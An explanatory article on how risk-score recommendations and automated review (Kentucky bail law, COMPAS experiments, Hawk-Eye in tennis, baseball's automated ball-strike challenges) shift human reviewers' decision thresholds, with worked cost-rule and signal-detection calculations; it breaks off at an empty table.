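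The Dane County trial researchers tested for spillovers and found none that were statistically significant. Raji and Liu object that the test only shuffled the order of the cases. Shuffling doesn't change the share of cases with advice, so the test could not detect a judge who responds to that share.

Their model assumes that decisions on cases without advice stay the same, but in practice these may shift too. A judge who has watched the tool recommend release for hundreds of people with one missed court date may start to release such people even when it gives no recommendation. Suppose her crossing point was 18% before the experiment, and during it is 25% on cases with advice and 21% on cases without. Comparing the two sets of cases would then show only about half of the true change in log-odds.

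An experiment can measure both kinds of spillover by showing some judges advice on every case, some on a random half of their cases and some on none. If judges in the middle group decide their cases without advice differently from judges who never see any, advice on some cases has affected decisions on others. If they follow the advice they see less often than judges who always see it, how much judges respond to advice depends on how often they see it.

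### Changing the score but not the case

Another approach is to show everyone a score and vary its value. An older online experiment did this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk on a ten-point scale. Participants read profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. One group saw each person's real score lowered by three points, and the other saw it raised by three, within the limits of the scale. Participants' own risk ratings averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores.

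In a companion experiment, the same researchers compared people who saw the real scores with people who saw none. Accuracy was 51.0% with the scores and 54.2% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone comparing only accuracy might therefore have concluded that participants ignored the scores, although the altered scores clearly influenced their ratings.

The altered scores changed participants' estimates of risk, which is different from changing how much risk they would accept. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions and had no reason to avoid one type of error more than the other. Following the scores was not necessarily a mistake, since nothing in the profile revealed that someone had altered them.

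If a study records decisions as well, the analyst can estimate how much weight a reviewer gives to the displayed score. Let r be the correct score, q the displayed one and w the weight on the display. Then

log-odds of rejection = b + a × [(1 − w) × logit r + w × logit q]

A regression on logit r and on the error, logit q − logit r, gives a as the first coefficient and a × w as the second. If these are 2 and 0.5, w is 0.25. If a display then overstates every defendant's log-odds by 0.8, the judge's estimates rise by 0.2. Her crossing point on the correct score falls from 18% to 15%, which makes her look stricter even though her risk threshold is still 18%.

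Real tools sometimes produce false scores by accident, which lets researchers study errors that a court could hardly introduce on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child maltreatment hotline whose staff used a risk tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool showed the wrong score for some reports. Staff changed their decisions after they began using the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that the tool had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and that staff could look up the correct information themselves.

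The finding is good evidence that staff did not simply copy the tool, but weaker evidence that they noticed its mistakes. A worker who reads the file will usually agree with a correct score more often than with a wrong one, even if she never sees the score. To show that she detects errors, the analyst would need to compare her decisions with those she would have made on the same reports without the display. The errors also arose from families' histories, so unlike random errors, they may have been more common in some kinds of case than in others.

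Staff may correct mistakes less often when the right information is harder to find. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines to test whether the guidelines affected judges. Mistakenly high or low recommendations did change the sentences.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Albright's study of Kentucky comes closest to isolating the effect of a recommendation on real decisions. Before the 2011 law, officials already calculated a risk score from twelve yes-or-no questions. The most heavily weighted item, a new charge while another case was pending, added 7 points. Scores from 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An official described the case to a judge by phone and could tell her the risk level but not the number of points. She decided within minutes.

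From June 8, 2011, the law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up 90% of cases. Judges had previously given lenient bail in about a third of cases, which corresponds to a risk-score cut-off of about 4 points, compared with 14 under the recommendation. Judges could still override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated.

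Albright's model of the judge differs slightly from the cost rule. Let q be the probability that the defendant commits a new offence or misses court if released without money bail, and let k be the probability that he can't pay if the judge demands money and so stays in jail. C_M is the cost to her of misconduct after lenient bail, and C_D is the cost of jailing someone. She demands money if

q × C_M > k × C_D

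so her risk threshold is k × C_D / C_M. Jailing someone costs her the same whether or not he was dangerous, because nobody can find out what he would have done. She also escapes blame for misconduct after she has demanded money.

If C_M is 9, C_D is 1 and k is 0.9, the threshold is 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame for misconduct, the threshold rises to 20%, compared with 18% under the cost rule. The model also gives a lower threshold for defendants who are more likely to be able to pay. If k is 0.45 and the costs stay at their original values, the threshold is 5%.

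Under the model, if recommendations matter only because they carry information about risk, the law should have had no effect, since judges could already learn the risk level. If recommendations reduce blame, lenient bail should have become more common among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same among high-risk ones.

The first prediction is less secure than it looks because, as Albright notes, the risk levels ranked defendants without giving the probability of misconduct. A judge who had assumed that "moderate" meant a 30% risk might have inferred from the law that it meant a lower one. She would then have released more people because of new information, even though she had always known their risk levels.

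Albright uses difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the rate of lenient bail among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, from the change among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as pressure on judges to empty the jails. The method assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the law.

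By this method, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, or about half. Albright puts the sample at about 131,000 cases, but the table of these estimates lists 142,466 observations and an increase of 16 points. Lenient bail became more common at every score from 0 to 13 and hardly changed among high-risk defendants. The two groups did not appear to diverge before the law, but the data cover less than three months of that period because Kentucky had changed the scoring formula in March 2011.

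The effect on actual detention may have been much smaller. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 37 points. Albright counts first bail decisions, and some people who received lenient bail after the law would otherwise have paid bail and gone home.

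### The jump at 14 points

A defendant with 13 points has nearly the same risk as one with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation. If nothing else changed at that cut-off, the difference in the rate of lenient bail between the two scores would be the effect of the recommendation on marginal cases. But the risk label also changed there, from moderate to high, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rose from about 40% to about 60%.

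Both of these differences existed before the law. Albright therefore subtracts the jump before the law from the jump after it, a method called difference-in-discontinuities. The table shows this calculation and the same one for the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Jump in lenient bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
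|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between 5 and 6 points | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with 14 points, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

The law required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore, so some of the 6.2 points may come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. Albright estimates how often judges had heard it before the law by comparing the two jumps at the lower boundary, shown in the second row. Since 7.9 is 80% of 9.9, she concludes that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases.

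Let R be the effect of the recommendation and L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Before the law, judges used the label in 80% of cases, so the law added the other 20% of its effect:

6.2 = R + 0.2 × L

The earlier jump at 14 points combines 80% of the label's effect with the effect of the felony convictions, F:

6.5 = 0.8 × L + F

If felony convictions made judges stricter or had no effect, F is zero or more and L is at most 8.1. R is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% over the rate at 14 points.

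This range ignores the uncertainty in the 80%, which is a ratio of two estimates, one of them from the short period before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, L could be as high as 13 and the lower limit for R would fall to about zero. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a post on the *Kentucky Law Journal*'s website, claims that many judges chose not to use the tool before the law. The post is a weaker source than Albright's data, but it gives a reason to doubt the 80%. There are also few cases with high scores. So few defendants scored above 17 points that Albright doesn't plot them, which leaves four scores on the high side of the cut-off.

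In a separate test that does not use the 80% figure, Albright looks at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero. Judges could tell that these people were low risk without hearing the label, yet the share of them given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to judges learning people's risk levels.

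Albright's estimate for marginal cases has shrunk across versions of the paper, from 50% in March 2024 to 40% in November 2024 and 30–40% in April 2025. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website still gave 30–40% in June 2026. Albright (2025) lists the paper on her CV as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, so the figure could change again.

### Recommendations as costly defaults

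In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the extra penalty for mistakes made against the advice turns a recommendation into a default that is risky to leave. They give an institutional and a psychological reason for this penalty. A mistake against the advice may bring an audit or a public backlash. It may also feel worse to the reviewer, because prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a bad result after ignoring the recommendation feels like a loss if the recommendation sets the reviewer's reference point.

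The penalty makes reviewers follow advice more often than the evidence justifies, which wastes information that only they have. In the earlier example, the reviewer and the machine each receive a number between 0 and 1, and a case is bad if the two add up to at least 1. With costs of 9 and 1, a reviewer working alone has an average error cost of 0.45 per case. Using the recommendation well halves this to 0.225. Now suppose that wrongly rejecting a case after advice to accept feels ten times as bad to the reviewer as it otherwise would. After that advice, she accepts any case with a risk of up to 53%, and the average cost, excluding her private penalty, is 0.452. Her decisions are then slightly worse than they would be without the recommendation, even though it contains useful information.

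For this reason, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers give the more distorting recommendation less often, or have the tool give no advice when its prediction is uncertain. Either change would also alter what the advice means. If the machine in the example advised rejection on 20% of cases instead of 50%, a reviewer without any penalty would keep her risk threshold at 10% but lower the cut-off on her own number from 0.55 to 0.28 after advice to accept, and from 0.05 to 0.02 after advice to reject. An analyst who compares two versions of a tool must allow for this shift before attributing a change in cut-offs to blame.

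The model only partly fits Kentucky. When a judge there refuses release against the advice, nobody can show that she made a mistake, so a penalty for visible mistakes gives her little reason to follow advice to release. Albright's version, in which following the advice reduces the blame for a bad release, fits better.

### Blame, effort or obedience

Albright's evidence that judges worry about blame is mostly anecdotal. She quotes a report that judges in New York routinely said they released people only "because the law forced them to". In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics noted that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. But the New York remark could just as easily come from a judge obeying the law as from one protecting herself from blame.

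Saved effort could also explain the Kentucky result. After the law, a judge had to state a reason for requiring money bail for a moderate-risk defendant, but not for following the recommendation. If e is the burden of stating a reason, she requires money only when q × C_M is greater than k × C_D + e, so her threshold is (k × C_D + e) / C_M. With the values from the earlier example, an e of 0.9 raises the threshold from 10% to 20%, as halving the blame does. Saying a few words on the phone seems a small burden, but it may have mattered because the judge made the whole decision in minutes.

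Obedience is harder to rule out. McKay describes the law as an attempt to reduce the cost of the state's jail population, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should. If judges had generally wanted to help the legislature reduce that population, they would probably have released more high-risk defendants too, but the rate for that group held steady. They may still have been obeying the specific recommendation.

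Experiments could separate these accounts by changing one feature of the recommendation at a time.

| Change to the experiment | If blame matters | If effort matters | If obedience matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace a decision to the judge | Effect shrinks | No change | No change |
| Judges must give a reason for either decision | No change | Effect shrinks | No change |
| The same advice comes from an office with no authority over judges | Effect shrinks if the office can't share the blame | No change | Effect shrinks |

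The last change alone would not distinguish blame from obedience, so the experiment would also need the first. Albright's own description has become more cautious. She referred to "reputational cover" in the November 2024 abstract and to reduced liability in the April 2025 one, but in a later one she mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions". That wording also covers effort and, on a broad reading, obedience.

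There is little useful evidence from other settings so far. Albright cites David Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which found that release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the predictions.

### From an effect on decisions to a shift in the threshold

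The percentage increase in lenient bail depends heavily on the starting rate, so an increase of 30–40% does not mean that judges' risk thresholds rose by 30–40%. In Albright's difference-in-differences estimates, lenient bail rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60% for defendants with a score of 0, a relative increase of 25%. For those with a score of 13, it rose by 10.1 points from 18%, a relative increase of nearly 60%. The log-odds of lenient bail rose by similar amounts, 0.7 and 0.6. A shift in the crossing point would produce a similar change in log-odds at both ends of the range if the slope stayed the same.

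To convert that change into a threshold, the analyst has to divide it by the slope of the judge's curve with respect to the log-odds of misconduct. A change of 0.6 would raise a judge's threshold from 10% to 13% if the slope were 2, and to 27% if it were 0.5. The analyst cannot tell from the Kentucky data which slope is closer to the truth. The scores are in points rather than probabilities, and courts can check the misconduct rate at each score only for the defendants they release. Judges were also told only which of three risk levels a defendant was in, and Albright finds that they treated moderate-risk defendants much the same whether the defendants had 6 points or 13.

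To measure the threshold, a study would need cases on both sides of the crossing point, each with a calibrated risk score that stays the same in all conditions. All the judges would see the same information about risk, and the study would randomise whether a recommendation appeared with it. Randomising between judges as well as between cases would show whether advice on one case affected decisions on others.

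The study would also have to ask judges how likely they think misconduct is, because the recommendation may change that estimate. The analyst can then fit the rejection curve twice, once against the risk score and once against the judge's own estimate. If the judge's estimates are honest and complete, the second curve crosses at her risk threshold.

Suppose a judge's curves both cross at 18% without the recommendation. With the recommendation, she estimates 15% for defendants who score 18%, and her estimates for everyone else fall by the same amount in log-odds. Her curve against her own estimates now crosses at 22%, and her curve against the risk score at 26%. The crossing point on the risk score has risen by 0.47 in log-odds. Her lower estimates account for 0.22 of this rise, and a higher risk threshold accounts for the other 0.25.

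Asking judges to estimate risk may itself make them think harder about it, so researchers should ask only a random half of the judges and check whether the others decide differently. The judges who are asked should give their estimates before they decide. Otherwise they may choose numbers that justify decisions they have already made, and a shift in a judge's threshold would look like a change in her beliefs.

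## Threshold shifts among tennis and baseball umpires under automated review

In Kentucky, the judge saw the recommendation before deciding. Tennis line judges and baseball umpires make their calls without advice, but a player can then ask a camera system to check the call, and the system publicly overturns it if it is wrong. If officials' first calls change after such a system is introduced, the cause cannot be that they saw its answer beforehand. The prospect of a public reversal may have changed how they weigh the two kinds of mistake, or earlier reversals may have taught them something about their own errors.

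Officiating also avoids two problems that studies of bail face. Cameras record where every ball went, regardless of the official's call or whether a player challenged it, so an analyst can count both kinds of mistake. A line judge also has no private information that would justify calling a ball out when it landed in. In tennis, the officials are the reviewers, an "in" call accepts the ball, an "out" call rejects it, and a bad case is a ball that landed out.

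### Line calls before and after Hawk-Eye

Hawk-Eye reconstructs a ball's path using six to ten cameras, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its maker. Top men's tournaments began to let players challenge line calls in March 2006. Players get two or three challenges per set and keep the ones they win. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' first calls in 109 matches without review and 589 matches with it, which was possible because Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before challenges began.

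The records do not include the calls themselves, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. If a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, for example, the officials must have called it in. Where a challenge had succeeded, the researchers restored the original call so that they would not credit the officials with Hawk-Eye's corrections.

Before review, officials wrongly called "in" 25.0% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for ball speed, score and match type. Wrong "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points. Neither change is statistically significant alone (p = 0.052 and 0.256). Comparing the two changes is a better test of a threshold shift, because a general gain or loss of accuracy would move both error rates in the same direction. The change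 in the error rate just outside the line exceeded the average change in the two nearest 20 mm bands inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

The paper's counts for all balls within 100 mm of the line also allow a calculation of sensitivity and criterion.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Balls that landed out | 1,189 | 6,636 |
| Share of these called out (hit rate) | 87.6% | 86.8% |
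| Balls that landed in | 1,433 | 7,554 |
| Share of these called out (false-alarm rate) | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.19 | 2.30 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.06 | 0.04 |

The criterion rose by 0.10, so officials needed slightly more evidence to call a ball out. If the calls were independent, the 95% intervals would be 0.03 to 0.17 for that shift and −0.02 to 0.25 for the change in d'. Calls from the same tournament are probably correlated, which would make the true intervals wider. The shift looks small partly because most balls more than 20 mm from the line are easy to call.

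Officials' overall error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review (standard error 0.8), so there is no sign that they became careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes. The improvement came from shots during rallies. On serves, the overall error rate did not change, but it rose by 7.3 percentage points for balls within 20 mm of the line.

The study's main weakness is that tournaments did not adopt review at random. Almost all the matches without review were earlier ones, from only seven tournaments. When Almog and colleagues kept only events observed both with and without review, the contrast fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.152). A senior official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that training and staffing had not changed substantially. This makes another cause less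 likely, but the estimate still depends on a few early tournaments.

### The cost of being overturned

Mistaken "in" and "out" calls have different remedies. If officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it landed out, the challenger normally wins the point. If they call it out and it landed in, the call has already stopped play, and the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, based on whether the call hindered the players. Players can dispute that decision too, so officials may prefer to avoid mistaken "out" calls.

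A 2024 version of the tennis paper explained the shift with a structural model in which being overruled has a psychological cost, according to Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. The cost rule can express the same idea. Let v be the chance that review overturns a mistake, L the cost to the official of a mistake that stands, and K the cost of one that review overturns. The expected cost of a mistake is then

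(1 − v) × L + v × K

with separate values for each kind of mistake. The risk threshold is the expected cost of a mistaken "out" call divided by the sum of the two expected costs.

Within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Suppose either mistake carries a loss of 1 if it stands and 2 if Hawk-Eye overturns it. The expected loss is then 1.34 for a mistaken "in" call and 1.22 for a mistaken "out" call, so the probability of the ball being out at which officials should call it out falls from 50% to 48%. They should therefore call slightly more balls out, but they called fewer. If an overturned "out" call instead carries a loss of 4 because of the argument that follows, the threshold rises to 55%. The remedy for an overturned call can therefore explain the shift only if officials dislike those arguments enough to outweigh the greater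 chance that players will expose a mistaken "in" call.

Learning could also explain the shift. Before review, officials called 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in"; with review, they called 49.0% "in". If about half of those balls landed in, officials had been too quick to call them out. Almog and colleagues note that research on how people perceive moving objects would predict such an error. Watching replays may have taught officials to correct it, in which case they would call more balls in even if they weighed wrong "in" and "out" calls as before. The share of "in" calls rose gradually, by about 0.6 percentage points a month, which fits learning somewhat better than an incentive that applied from the first day. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Almog and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

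Whatever its cause, the shift affects how much review helps. For every 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line, 9.0 mistakes remained after Hawk-Eye's corrections. If officials had made the same mistakes as before and review had corrected the same proportion, 10.2 would have remained. Compared with that projection, the actual total includes 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls. If a mistaken "in" call does more than four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, a forecast that ignores the officials' response will overstate the benefit of review.

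### The location and width of the strike zone

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls a strike if he judges that it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, and a ball if he judges that it did not. As a review decision, a strike accepts the pitch and a ball rejects it, and a pitch outside the zone is a bad case. In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike System, which lets the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge a call. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if the call is overturned.

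Lee and colleagues analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season. They fitted a logistic curve at each edge of the zone, with distance in place of a risk score:

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x + α) / σ))

Here x is how many inches inside the edge the pitch passed, and is negative for pitches outside it. The umpire calls half of the pitches at x = −α strikes, so his own boundary lies α inches outside the edge. The width σ, which is 1 divided by the slope, measures how gradually his calls change from ball to strike.

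The league had moved the point at which it records a pitch's position from the front of home plate to the middle, so the researchers recalculated the older positions from each pitch's speed and acceleration to make the seasons comparable. They measured every season against the same reference zone and restored the umpire's original call wherever a challenge had overturned it. To study one edge of the zone at a time, they kept only pitches within three inches of an edge and away from the corners.

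If σ reflects how imprecisely the umpire sees the pitch, his boundary also implies a risk threshold. Suppose that pitches are spread evenly near the edge and that his perception is right on average. A pitch that seems to him to lie exactly on his boundary is then outside the zone with probability

p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−α / σ))

The table applies the two formulas to an invented umpire.

| | α (inches) | σ (inches) | Strikes called 1 inch outside | Strikes called 1 inch inside | Implied risk threshold |
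|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.9 | 44% | 88% | 71% |
| Boundary moves in | 0.3 | 0.9 | 31% | 81% | 58% |
| Width narrows | 0.8 | 0.6 | 42% | 95% | 79% |

In the last row, the boundary has not moved but the threshold has risen. An umpire who sees more precisely and keeps his threshold at 71% should move his boundary in from 0.8 to 0.53 inches. An analyst therefore needs both the boundary and the threshold, just as a criterion is hard to interpret if d' has changed.

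### What changed in 2026

Umpires had been changing for years before review began, so Lee and colleagues fitted a straight line to the estimates for 2015 to 2025 and extended it by one season. In 2026, the boundary was significantly farther in than this forecast at the bottom, inside (nearest the batter) and outside edges of the zone, with the largest differences at the bottom and outside. The top edge stayed within its predicted range. The widths did not differ significantly from their forecasts at any edge, so a sudden gain in precision probably does not explain the boundary's movement.

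Comparing 2026 with the average of the previous eleven seasons would credit review with years of gradual improvement. For four-seam fastballs near an edge, umpires called strikes on 41.9% of pitches outside the reference zone in 2015–2025 and 25.0% in 2026. They called balls on about 15% of pitches inside it in both periods. By the formulas for known right answers, those rates imply that d' rose from 1.2 to 1.7. The width for these pitches narrowed from 1.00 to 0.82 inches, in line with the earlier trend.

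The trend may be distorted if umpires began adjusting their calls before review was introduced. FanSided's *ABS is changing MLB umpire behavior more than anyone expected* (2026) reports that called strikes just outside the zone fell from 2.1% of all pitches in 2024 to 1.6% in 2025, a year before the system was introduced in the regular season, and only to 1.5% in the first third of 2026. FanSided attributes the 2025 drop to umpires anticipating the system. If so, a forecast that treats 2025 as an ordinary season will understate the effect of review. But the figures are unadjusted, and a change in where pitchers threw could have produced part of the drop.

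Another difficulty is that automated review came with a new strike zone. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside Baseball* that the automated zone differs from the one in the rulebook. The rulebook zone is three-dimensional, with a top and bottom that depend on the batter's stance. The automated zone is a flat rectangle at the middle of home plate, extending from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. An umpire who learned the new edges would change where he draws the line between balls and strikes even if he did not mind being overturned.

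Lee and colleagues adjust for differences between each season's official zone and their reference zone. They still describe the result as a departure from the trend rather than an effect of review, because every umpire got the new zone and the challenge system at the same time. The new definition explains the shift at the bottom edge more easily than the one at the outside edge, since the rulebook and automated zones are both as wide as home plate. It could also affect calls at the sides, because a curving pitch can clip the rulebook zone in front of the plate's midpoint and miss the automated zone.

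Umpires' thresholds also varied from pitch to pitch long before automated review. *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, Green and Daniels's study of over a million calls from 2009 to 2011, found that the probability of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the zone when the batter had two strikes and a third would put him out. The zone grew when he had three balls and a fourth would give him first base. In 2026, umpires moved their boundaries inward in all four of the situations that Lee and colleagues display, but the order stayed the same, from widest at three balls and no strikes to tightest at no balls and two strikes. The prospect of reversal therefore did not remove umpires' apparent reluctance to make the decisive call.

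### After a reversal

The technology and the official strike zone don't change within a match or game, which should make officials' responses to a reversal easier to see. Almog and colleagues find that officials called more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and more of them out after it overturned an "in" call. Compared with the change after an upheld call of the same kind, the shifts were 11.5 points toward "in" (p = 0.004) and 6.7 points toward "out" (p = 0.078).

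Lee and colleagues report a similar result in baseball. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary at that edge of the strike zone moved outward for the rest of the game, compared with games in which the system upheld such a call (p = 0.014). It moved inward after the system changed a strike to a ball, but not significantly (p = 0.145). The other three edges showed no significant change, and neither shift was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game.

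Both comparisons may exaggerate the adjustment, because the calls before the reversal include the mistake itself. Suppose a line judge never adapts and always calls "in" on 60% of balls that land just inside the line. If Hawk-Eye overturns her second such call of the match, that call must have been "out", so on average only about 30% of her first two calls were "in". Her later calls return to 60%, which makes her seem to have learned from the reversal.

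One call can matter this much because the tennis data contain only about five balls per match within 20 mm of the line, and the baseball data contain about eight pitches per game at each edge. Comparing reversals with upheld calls removes only part of the problem, since an "out" call is less surprising when the ball really was out. In baseball, the distortion would appear only at the edge where the umpire made the mistake and would be gone by the next game, which is the pattern Lee and colleagues found. Neither paper mentions a correction for this when describing its method. Running the same regressions on simulated officials who never adapt would show how much of the effect is real.

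This distortion does not readily explain one part of the tennis result. Each overturned "out" call moved later calls 8.9 points more than each overturned "in" call did (p = 0.032), which would make sense if officials particularly dislike the arguments over replays. But when Almog and colleagues measured both responses against upheld calls, the difference shrank to 4.9 points and was not significant (p = 0.363).

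### Players choose which calls the system checks

Blum (2026) reports in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that the baseball system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season. Players challenge the calls they think are wrong, so the overturn rate depends on their judgement as well as the umpire's and doesn't measure how often umpires miss close calls. Among four-seam fastballs within three inches of an edge, about 20% of calls in 2026 disagreed with the automated zone. Through July 6, catchers won 58.8% of their challenges and batters 47.8%, according to *Arizona Diamondbacks weigh risk and reward in MLB's ABS challenge era* (2026).

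Players' choices also determine how likely each kind of mistake is to be exposed. Lee and colleagues looked at calls that were wrong by one to three inches when the wronged team still had a challenge. Batters contested about 19–30% of the wrong strikes, while pitchers and catchers contested about 31–65% of the wrong balls. Suppose the true chances of reversal are 25% for a wrong strike and 50% for a wrong ball. An umpire who cared only about avoiding reversals would call a ball only when more than 67% sure (0.50/0.75) that the pitch was outside the strike zone, and would otherwise call a strike. A wish to avoid reversals therefore explains the boundary's inward move in 2026, toward fewer strikes, only if umpires had previously wanted to be more than 67% sure before calling a ball.

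A stronger test would compare calls by the same umpire when the two teams differ in their ability to challenge. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, as evidence that unequal pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within games. The pressure can become unequal when one team runs out of challenges. In one game, Seattle batter Randy Arozarena lost both of his team's challenges two batters into the bottom of the first inning.

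The formula predicts which way the threshold should move. Suppose each type of mistake carries a penalty for the umpire of 1 if it stands and 2 if the system overturns it, with the same 25% and 50% chances of reversal.

| Teams able to challenge | Expected cost of a wrong strike | Expected cost of a wrong ball | Threshold for calling a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.25 | 1.50 | 55% |
| Only the fielding team | 1.00 | 1.50 | 60% |
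| Only the batting team | 1.25 | 1.00 | 44% |

The strike zone is defined the same way in all three rows, so a change in definition cannot explain any difference between them. However, teams do not run out of challenges at random. A team loses a challenge only when the system upholds the umpire's call, and being upheld may itself make the umpire more confident in his calls.

The analyst also has to use the umpire's original calls, before any challenge. Razzball, a fantasy-baseball site, calculates that about five more incorrect calls per hundred stand against a team with no challenges left than against a team with both. Final calls would show such a gap even if umpires treated both teams identically, because a team with no challenges left can no longer have mistakes corrected.

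### Reviewers without a camera

The loss formula applies to any reviewer whose decisions a system can reverse. Suppose a loan officer loses 9 if she approves a bad loan and 1 if she refuses a good one, so she refuses any loan with more than a 10% chance of being bad. Her bank then introduces a system that checks only approvals and stops half of the bad loans before the bank pays them out. If each reversal embarrasses her so much that she counts it as a loss of 13, her expected loss from approving a bad loan rises to 11, and she becomes stricter, lowering her threshold to 8%. If she counts a reversal as a loss of only 4, because the bank loses no money, her expected loss falls to 6.5, and she becomes more lenient, raising her threshold to 13%.

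Threshold shifts are harder to measure in lending than in tennis. An analyst can use a risk score in place of the ball's distance from the line, but a loan officer may know things that the score leaves out. A reversal also shows only that the system disagreed with the officer, so an analyst who treats the system's answers as correct will mistake copying the system for accuracy. The baseball results have a mild form of this problem, because the error rates for earlier seasons are based on a strike zone that umpires had not been asked to call.

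Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the reviewing algorithm is highly accurate, because people can reasonably dispute the decisions of one that is often wrong. For example, a loan officer whose refusals turn out well may not be embarrassed when such an algorithm overrules her.

Some of the method carries over. A bank could run the system silently for several months before letting it reverse decisions, just as Hawk-Eye ran silently at tournaments without challenges, and store each officer's first decision separately from the final one. It could then randomly assign officers different chances of review for approvals and refusals, and tell them those chances. If the prospect of reversal affects their thresholds, officers who face different chances should treat applicants with the same risk score differently, even before the system has overturned any of their decisions.

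## Estimating threshold changes when outcomes are known only for accepted cases

Bail and lending decisions have selective labels, unlike sports data in which a camera records where every ball lands. The analyst can count failures, meaning accepted cases that turn out bad, but not the bad cases among those rejected.

Adjusting for recorded facts does not tell us how rejected cases would have turned out, because the reviewer may have rejected a case for a reason that nobody wrote down. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are therefore unknown, but some comparisons still show how a recommendation changed her decisions.

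### Why the failure rate is not the threshold

The failure rate among accepted cases is an average over all of them, and most may be much safer than the riskiest case the reviewer would accept. The failure rate can therefore be well below her threshold, and the two may not move together.

Suppose a loan officer accepts every applicant whose risk of default is below 20%, and each accepted applicant has a risk of either 5% or 15%. If the two groups are equally large, 10% of her loans default. If the safer group grows to 80% of the total, only 7% default. Her threshold is still 20%, but the lower default rate makes her seem stricter.

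Outcome rates among accepted cases can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate it with police searches, where the outcome is visible only if the officer searches the car. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. An officer who searches everyone above 10% will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers he searches and 50% of the black drivers. The gap suggests that he searches black drivers on weaker evidence, although he applies the same threshold to both groups.

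A recommendation can create the same illusion by improving the reviewer's information. In the earlier example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the reviewer and the machine each receive one number. The recommendation raises her acceptance rate from 10% to 30%, but her threshold stays at 10%. The failure rate among the cases she accepts falls from 5% to 0.8%, so she appears to have become much stricter.

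The failure rate among accepted cases sets a lower limit on a reviewer's threshold. If she estimates risk correctly and applies a single threshold, the risk of every case she accepts is at or below it, so the average risk is too. If 10% of the cases she accepts fail, her threshold is at least 10%.

### Randomising the recommendation

If recommendations are randomly assigned to cases, the analyst can measure the change in both kinds of error without seeing outcomes for rejected cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues prove this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Random assignment gives the groups with and without recommendations the same base rate of bad cases, apart from chance. Every bad case is either accepted or rejected, so each extra bad case among the accepted ones means one fewer among the rejected ones, and the same is true of good cases.

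The table applies this to a court that hears 1,000 cases with a recommendation and 1,000 without.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
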